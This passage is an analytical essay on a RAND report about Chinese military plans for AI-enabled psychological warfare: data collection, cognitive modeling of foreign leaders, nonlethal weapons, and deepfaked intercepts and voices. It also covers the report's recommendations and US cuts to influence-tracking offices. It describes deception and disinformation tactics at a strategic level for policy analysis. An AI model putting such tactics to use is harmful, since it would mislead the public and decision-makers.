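2. Software searches the material for words such as "rumors" and for unusual movements of people in video, and compares new data with old.
3. The results go into a command system with a module for each stage of the operation, so that commanders can revise the message.

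The authors cited Chinese internet companies, which already used people's clicks and purchases to decide what to show them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a shopping site can show two versions of a page to similar customers and count the sales. In a war, people might withdraw their savings or leave a city because of a propaganda campaign or because missiles were landing nearby. More data would describe the change in their behavior in greater detail but wouldn't show what caused it.

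Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists Chinese hacks that took data from the U.S. government's personnel office, the health insurer Anthem, the credit bureau Equifax and the hotel chain Marriott. The FBI attributed the Equifax theft to a PLA research institute. None of this shows that China stole the records for psychological warfare, but it could reuse them for that. Small signs suggest that the PLA also studies individuals. A report on a 2012 military exercise mentioned a database containing the "psychological weaknesses" of enemy commanders. In 2017 and 2018 a Base 311 researcher published profiles of India's defense minister, its foreign secretary and Britain's foreign secretary.

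Getting the data to the people who need it may be harder. Government departments keep their records to themselves, a problem Chinese officials call "information islands." A researcher at another PLA political institute warned about this in 2005, and others were still complaining in 2010 and 2016. The 2016 writers blamed departmental interests and security rules, and wanted senior leaders to force the departments to share. In 2019, the private companies Alibaba and Tencent also reportedly refused to give the government customers' financial data for a national credit scoring system. Beijing has since tightened its control over such companies, but their records are mostly about Chinese citizens.

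### Cognitive modeling

Cognitive modeling is meant to turn such data into a prediction. The fullest account is an April 2018 article by Wang Ruifa, Luo Yuyan and Liao Dongsheng of the National University of Defense Technology. They define cognitive modeling as building computer models of mental processes such as perception, attention, memory, learning and problem solving. It would combine psychology and neuroscience with artificial neural networks.

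The model's inputs describe the people conducting the operation, the target, the information, the medium that carries it, the surrounding environment and the feedback. The model simulates how the target perceives, remembers and thinks about the message, and whether the target's emotions, will, attitude and behavior change as a result. A separate simulation represents the wider flow of information. An operator could in principle test several versions of a message on the model, choose the one it predicts the target will accept, and correct the model after seeing the real response.

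Wang and his coauthors expected three benefits from modeling. It would improve the theory of psychological warfare and help extend it from enemy troops to whole societies in support of national strategy. It would make training more realistic and give planners data for choosing tactics. It would also help measure results through an AI system that combined several kinds of assessment, perhaps including brain imaging. Their ultimate goal was to change attitudes, which falls short of the control of behavior that Guo wrote about.

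They admitted that current models could not give "complete insight" and could represent only certain mental processes. They also acknowledged that defense was easier, because the PLA could collect samples from its own soldiers and measure how their behavior changed. The scholarship was thin in places. Their definition of cognitive modeling appears to come from a 2003 paper on a workbook that helps older drivers assess their own driving.

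Beauchamp-Mustafaga raises an objection that he did not find in the PLA literature. If the PLA builds its models on Chinese soldiers because they are the people it can measure, the models may be inaccurate for foreign leaders. The two groups differ in their circumstances as well as their nationality. A soldier under fire reacts to a loudspeaker with little time or information, whereas a president has advisers, intelligence reports, allies and voters to consider, and often decides as part of a group. Leaders also face very few crises, and no two are alike, so the PLA would have few chances to discover errors in its model before relying on it.

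Other PLA researchers were less hopeful about simulation. The PLA depends heavily on computer models, partly because it has little recent combat experience. A 2009 textbook had called for a model of psychological warfare to estimate its effects on enemy morale, fear and war-weariness. But in March 2018, a month before the article on cognitive modeling appeared, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that modeling actions in the cognitive domain was "not yet possible". In 2019 a group at Northwestern Polytechnical University still listed the simulation of human thinking as a major unsolved problem, though a 2020 article suggested some progress.

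The PLA's later purchasing plans suggest a focus on groups of people. It requested a platform for simulating how messages spread through social networks. Such a platform might help a propagandist choose which accounts to use, but predicting whether a prime minister will send warships is a different kind of problem.

### The dispute over neocortical warfare

PLA researchers have also disagreed about how much of this is science. The best example is their debate over "neocortical warfare", a phrase from Richard Szafranski's 1994 article in the U.S. Army journal *Military Review*. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain involved in reasoning and language, but Szafranski used the word mostly as a metaphor. He argued that military power resides in the mind and the will, and that a skillful state could reach its goals without fighting.

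Some early Chinese writers understood it in roughly that way, as a matter of stratagem, but Feng Zhengzhi of the Third Military Medical University took it literally. In a 2013 article, he and a coauthor described using technology to stimulate enemy soldiers' brains so strongly that they would lose consciousness, surrender or even kill themselves.

In February 2019, three researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences published a rebuttal. They found that foreign researchers had largely abandoned the idea by 2004. Chinese researchers took it up in 2005 and were still writing about it in 2016. The three researchers accused PLA authors of using the concept "as an argument, rather than a target of research". In their view, Feng had asserted that progress in brain science would make such attacks possible without investigating whether it would. They called for military theory with a scientific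 and practical basis.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the military may have funded the rebuttal because senior officials wanted to make the field more realistic. But the same commission paid for Feng's next proposal, a "psycho-virus" that would attack soldiers through brain-computer interfaces. Feng imagined that a sentence or an expression, once implanted, would copy itself and destroy normal thought. He and his coauthor conceded that the mechanism was unclear, which in PLA writing usually means that a capability is far off.

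The critics were skeptical of only part of the field. They endorsed "command of the mind" as a sound goal, and they worked at an academy whose head in 2015, He Fuchu, had predicted weapons for "precisely controlling" people's consciousness. The dispute shows that PLA researchers can publicly attack one another's weakest ideas and that the military will fund the criticism, but not that the skeptics won.

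Other doubtful stories have circulated for longer. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found 28 Chinese publications from 1997 to 2021 that contained the words "Jesus", "Somalia" and "hologram". Several of them are PLA articles that claim the United States projected an image of Jesus onto a sandstorm and that Somalis surrendered when they saw it.

### What has changed since 2021

The public evidence since then gives the ambitious proposals little support. Takagi studied *PLA Daily* essays from 2023 and 2024 and found that the boldest ideas were still largely theoretical. He argues that outsiders often mistake China's aim for "mind control". He thinks the real question is whether the PLA has built AI into its doctrine and planning in ways that speed up its own decisions or disrupt the enemy's.

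U.S. officials have described something closer to the older ambitions. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a Pentagon report that said the PLA was exploring "neurocognitive warfare" capabilities that use neuroscience and psychology against adversaries. The report gave no details about these capabilities, so it could refer to a weapons program or to more articles like Feng's. It also mentioned work on detecting emotions and on making Chinese troops more mentally agile, which would fit the reading and strengthening categories.

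The most specific recent plan relies on the much older methods of siege warfare and does not require reading or modeling anyone's brain. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes a concept for capturing Taiwan's capital that Chinese military researchers circulated in restricted channels in March 2025 and that is not yet doctrine. It aims to break the Taiwanese people's will to fight, partly by "collapsing cognitive cohesion", while cutting the city off from outside help, breaking the systems that keep it running and destroying its ability to recover.

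## The imagined U.S.-China conflict and the advice to Washington

To work out what the new tools might change, Beauchamp-Mustafaga imagined China using them against the United States in peacetime, in a crisis and in a war. The scenario assumes that the tools exist, although there is little sign of the most ambitious ones. He also mostly constructed it himself, combining general principles from textbooks with research articles that fitted the story, because he found few, if any, authoritative PLA texts on how to use psychological warfare in a particular conflict.

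The table gives his assessment of how PLA researchers want to use three capabilities for the five objectives of psychological warfare. The nonlethal weapons are devices that act on the body, such as lasers and microwaves.

| Objective | Manipulated content | Cognitive modeling | Nonlethal weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade leaders' decisionmaking | Primary | Supporting | – |
| Weaken troops' will to fight | Supporting | – | Primary |
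| Undermine public support for the war | Supporting | – | – |
| Undermine the government from within | Supporting | Supporting | – |
| Support deterrence | Supporting | Primary | Supporting |

None of the three has the public as its main target, because the PLA leaves the public largely to public opinion warfare.

### Peacetime

In peacetime the PLA would mostly collect data. In a 2013 textbook, researchers at its Academy of Military Sciences advised studying a target's politics, public opinion and military psychology, and drafting plans before a war begins. The methods they listed were reading publications, observing people and questioning them under a false pretext. Big data would let the PLA collect this information on a much larger scale, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects the largest gain to be faster feedback.

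The PLA could try to influence leaders by using the methods of targeted advertising on a small group of officials. For example, it might spread stories about Japan's reluctance to cooperate with the U.S. military. If American officials then seemed worried about losing access to bases there, the PLA might credit its campaign and conclude that early threats or strikes against Japan would make Washington back off, even though the officials might have been worried all along.

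The most tangible change in peacetime would be the use of nonlethal weapons to harass troops so that they leave or stop coming. The targets could include the crews of warships sailing through waters China claims, U.S. personnel in Taiwan or Japan, and Taiwanese soldiers on outlying islands. In 2020, PLA Navy researchers asked for drones and unmanned boats that could carry such weapons. Lasers suit this kind of harassment because they have a long range and probably a low risk of escalation. However, a dazzled pilot could crash, and Washington might treat the crew's deaths as a serious incident.

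China could also use social media to amplify complaints about how Taiwan's military treats its troops, which would make service less attractive. Gershaneck and Chan, in *Political Warfare against Intervention Forces*, argue that China is already using influence operations, economic coercion and military intimidation to weaken Taiwan's resolve and prevent U.S. intervention. If they are right, the imagined case gives too little weight to peacetime, since it largely leaves out public opinion warfare.

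### Crisis

In a crisis, the PLA would focus on deterring the other side's leaders, and cognitive modeling would matter most. In 2017, researchers at the PLA's National Defense University described a deep learning model of deterrence, with a database of 20 strategic deterrence actions and a set of rules for behavior. One component represented how the adversary's leaders take in information and make decisions.

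A more modest use would be to check whether China's signals were getting through. According to the 2001 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, deterrence fails if the other side does not receive the message, finds it unclear or thinks it is a bluff. Software that monitored an adversary's communications for words such as "deterrence" might help China detect these failures.

The PLA might also try to deceive the leaders. In 2019 Gao Jinhu, the leading Chinese writer on strategic deception, and a coauthor wrote that a deceiver can overload targets with information, feed them false evidence piece by piece, or confirm what they already expect. The PLA could use deepfakes to tell the public that casualties would be terrible or that China was certain to win. Against troops, it could escalate from weapons that annoy to weapons that cause acute pain or unconsciousness.

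These plans could interfere with one another. Deterrence requires Washington to believe what Beijing tells it, but every fake that American analysts discover gives them a reason to doubt the next message. They might then dismiss a real warning. They might also think an attack that knocked soldiers unconscious was the start of the war.

### War

Once fighting began, the PLA would mainly try to make the enemy's leaders decide badly. It could plant false intelligence, such as a fake "intercepted" video of Chinese commanders ordering a landing in northern Taiwan when the real one was in the south. It could also imitate a leader's voice to give troops false orders. Some PLA writers also propose "public opinion decapitation", or discrediting leaders so thoroughly that they lose the authority to command. The writers' model is the U.S. treatment of Saddam Hussein in 2003. This conflicts with another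 Chinese goal, getting the enemy's leaders to order a surrender, because nobody would obey the order.

In 2011, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed different mixtures of truth and falsehood for different audiences. In peacetime, China would give truthful programming to its own people and to the world. In wartime, it would send the enemy's elites edited videos that mixed truth with lies, to turn them against the war. Enemy troops would get selected true information to put them under psychological pressure, while the wider population would get pure disinformation. The researchers listed its goal as making commanders decide wrongly, even though it was aimed at civilians.

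China's messages to soldiers would probably be personal. PLA writers admire the emails and texts that U.S. forces sent to Iraqi commanders in 2003, and one claimed in 2016 that these had more effect than tens of millions of leaflets. China could send similar messages about desertions and heavy losses, or reach soldiers through their families. If it used microwaves or similar weapons to kill, Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks it might target small U.S. air units at poorly guarded foreign airfields. A few casualties would be enough for such an attack to work if the news caused panic.

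His example for the public is a real one from November 2020, when Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, posted a fake image of an Australian soldier killing an Afghan child. Although the forgery was fairly obvious, it made headlines because Australia was dealing with a long-awaited report on possible war crimes. A better forgery released during a war could do more damage, but people who recognize a fake may become angrier at the country that sent it.

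### How false confidence could lead to war

Beauchamp-Mustafaga argues that whether these tools work may matter less than whether Beijing believes they do. He thinks it highly improbable that China will be able to outsmart Washington with a model of its decisions. But Chinese leaders could trust a model that doesn't work, and the danger would then develop in roughly this way:

1. PLA researchers build a model of American decisionmaking, and it performs well enough in tests to impress senior officers.
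2. The officers tell the Communist Party's leaders how much pressure the United States will take before it backs down.
3. In a crisis, Beijing pushes close to that limit. It takes risks it would otherwise avoid because it thinks it knows how the crisis will end.
4. The United States does something else. In his example, China disables an American aircraft carrier with a missile or a cyberattack and expects a retreat, but Washington sends two more carrier groups.
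5. Beijing has to improvise. It cannot take back the attack, and it planned its next move for a different response.

He says China's response at that point could be unpredictable. Surprising Beijing might give the United States an advantage, but it could also make the crisis more dangerous.

Even a good model would have trouble predicting a long crisis. Suppose, in an example that is not from the RAND report, that each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right and that errors are independent. The chance of getting five in a row right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so a plan that depended on all five would fail about two times in five. To have a 90 percent chance of success, the model would need to be right about 98 percent of the time at each step. Real errors would probably not be independent, since a model that was wrong about a president could make several wrong predictions in the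 same crisis. That would make five correct predictions in a row more likely than 59 percent, but it would also mean that after one error, others were more likely.

Beijing might not find out in time that its model was bad. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that China could test a model by seizing the Pratas Islands, a small Taiwanese outpost in the South China Sea, where failure would carry relatively little risk. But many people would guess without a model that the United States would not go to war over Pratas, so a correct prediction there would be poor evidence that the model could predict Washington's response to an invasion of Taiwan. It could still greatly improve the model's reputation in Beijing.

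It is hard to know how likely Chinese leaders are to trust such a model too much. "Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare" points to the Party's Marxist-Leninist belief that war follows scientific laws. But it also compares the idea to American enthusiasm in the early 2000s for overcoming the "fog of war" with better information, so people who aren't Marxists can be tempted too. It offers no evidence that senior Chinese leaders share the researchers' hopes. Governments have misjudged their enemies without any software, but a model's apparent precision could make it harder for an adviser with doubts to object.

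### Three possible futures

The report describes three directions that Chinese psychological warfare could take.

| Future | What China would do | Possible signs | Threat to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation embraced | Use targeted social media, fake video and false intelligence against leaders and troops | More language hiring at Base 311; deepfakes traced to the PLA | A "marginal increase" |
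| A bold new direction for warfare | Combine big data and cognitive modeling to predict or steer foreign leaders | Databases of adversaries' past behavior; predictions used in exercises | The most consequential for Chinese behavior; if it worked, U.S. decisions would no longer be unpredictable |
| The status quo, or "a failure of imagination" | Keep using aircraft, vehicles and drones for propaganda, perhaps with text messages | Unchanged exercises; less hiring and funding | Confined mostly to the battlefield and China's neighborhood; little effect on U.S. operations |

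Beauchamp-Mustafaga would not say which future was most likely. When he wrote, he saw few if any concrete signs that the PLA was about to leave the status quo. The PLA's later request for a deepfake system points toward the first future, while most of the evidence for the second is still articles.

He took the second future seriously partly because he thought the Strategic Support Force, which combined hacking with psychological warfare, might bring it about. Hackers would blind the enemy, and a series of planned moves would then let its leaders see just enough to conclude they were going to lose. This argument is weaker now because China has dissolved the force, although its hackers and Base 311 have probably stayed together.

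Nonlethal weapons could appear in any of the three futures. He does not expect them to embolden Beijing, since it would probably use them only after deciding to be more aggressive.

### Is "marginal" too low?

The "marginal" rating for information manipulation is easier to dispute now than it was in 2021. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote that the threat depended on the quality and volume of Chinese material and on whether it would influence anyone. Language models have since improved the quality and raised the possible volume. By September 2023, Marcellino and colleagues, including Beauchamp-Mustafaga, were warning of a new era of social media manipulation.

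He also writes that Beijing might start a war if it thought it could destroy an enemy's morale with manipulated information, because it would expect the enemy's military to collapse early. The tools in the first future could therefore cause the same overconfidence as those in the second, even if they had little effect on morale.

The known AI campaigns suggest that more material does not necessarily persuade more people. Leaders and troops can also check what they see. Analysts can compare a suspicious video with satellite images and other intelligence, and a soldier can confirm an order with a superior. Beauchamp-Mustafaga therefore thought the United States and its allies could limit the influence of Chinese material in many ways.

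That is convincing for a fake intercept but less so for the public, because no agency vets what voters read. "Marginal" still seems reasonable for leaders and troops, but it is harder to defend for public support, which a democracy needs to keep fighting a war.

### What the report recommends

The report makes ten recommendations, nine to the Defense Department and one to the intelligence agencies. Six of them ask the department to learn more about the PLA:

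- Watch for growing interest in predicting or influencing adversaries' decisions. This addresses the overconfidence problem. Analysts would collect Chinese research on cognitive modeling, look for databases of foreign behavior and follow military exercises.
- Study PLA theory and track new capabilities from research to use. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese articles about American "strategic psychological warfare" are descriptions or plans, or how much commanders influence which ideas get money.
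- Study the workforce, since a new tool is worthless without people who can operate it.
- Study operations and training. The PLA often tries out methods in an experimental unit before it spreads them, so its experimental psychological warfare unit could provide early warning.
- Follow "military-civil fusion", the policy of using the civilian economy for military purposes. Civilian companies could supply both technology and personal data.
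- Study what the PLA fears from foreign psychological warfare. It spends significant time and money on defense, and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* warned of increasingly intense efforts to incite defections.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid for this kind of research. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed on March 13, 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). In his memo, he reassigned its staff and canceled its contracts, but also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office around his priorities. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, argued that the closure would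 weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely.

Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget, according to the *Office of Net Assessment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites an October 2025 report in The Washington Post. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (July 2026) still lists Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions, so the restored office may have a lower rank. Research on the subject has continued elsewhere, and the 2026 study of PLA procurement requests supplied some of the evidence on new capabilities that Beauchamp-Mustafaga wanted.

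Two recommendations concern protecting troops. The department should prepare for attacks with nonlethal weapons and decide in advance how to respond, perhaps by publishing evidence or sanctioning the companies that made the weapons. Part of the argument rests on "Havana syndrome", the unexplained illnesses among U.S. personnel abroad. In the imagined case, Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites press reports that deliberate microwave attacks may have caused the illnesses, but in the recommendations he writes of China "following Russia's model", as if Russia's responsibility were settled. The laser incidents are better evidence for the same advice.

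RAND also recommends that the department protect troops from data collection and manipulated information, since tailored messages depend on personal data. This is the thinnest recommendation, consisting only of more education and awareness. That might help a soldier recognize a fake message, but it cannot retrieve records that hackers have already stolen.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga advises the intelligence agencies to watch for more Chinese deception aimed at them, through either public material or whatever they intercept. He worries most about deception combined with prediction. Chinese leaders might decide that convincing Washington of one false fact would keep it out of the war.

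Washington has since cut back its tracking of foreign influence. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, later dismantled the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the last federal body dedicated to the task. A fact sheet from her office, ODNI, described this as "refocusing" the center's functions and moving its core expertise to other intelligence offices. According to The Washington Times (2026), it was one of three centers she eliminated.

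The reductions continued in 2026. The annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director removed roughly 50 more people in June. Meanwhile, Chinese activity has continued. CNN (2026) cited a tracking firm's finding that Chinese state media accounts had repeatedly amplified Trump's attacks on Zohran Mamdani during New York's 2025 mayoral race. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has urged the government to put resources back into tracking such campaigns before the midterm elections.

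These offices mostly dealt with attempts to influence elections and the public. Other intelligence staff are responsible for detecting fake intercepts, and their work is secret, so the cuts do not show whether the agencies followed the advice on deception. The cuts are more relevant to the "marginal" rating, which was based on the assumption that the United States would take steps to reduce the threat.

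The last recommendation is to consider talks with the Chinese military about new technology, its effect on stability between the two countries and the acceptable scope of conflict. The problem is that some PLA concepts target whole societies as well as governments and armed forces. Beauchamp-Mustafaga sees a possible opening in Guo Yunfei's 2020 article, which called for ethical rules for brain science. But Guo also wanted to use such rules against countries that secretly develop "brain control", and PLA writers tend to suspect the United States of doing so. The limits of prediction might be an easier first subject. American officers could explain why their own hopes of overcoming the fog of war proved too high, though Chinese officers might suspect that this explanation was also psychological warfare.
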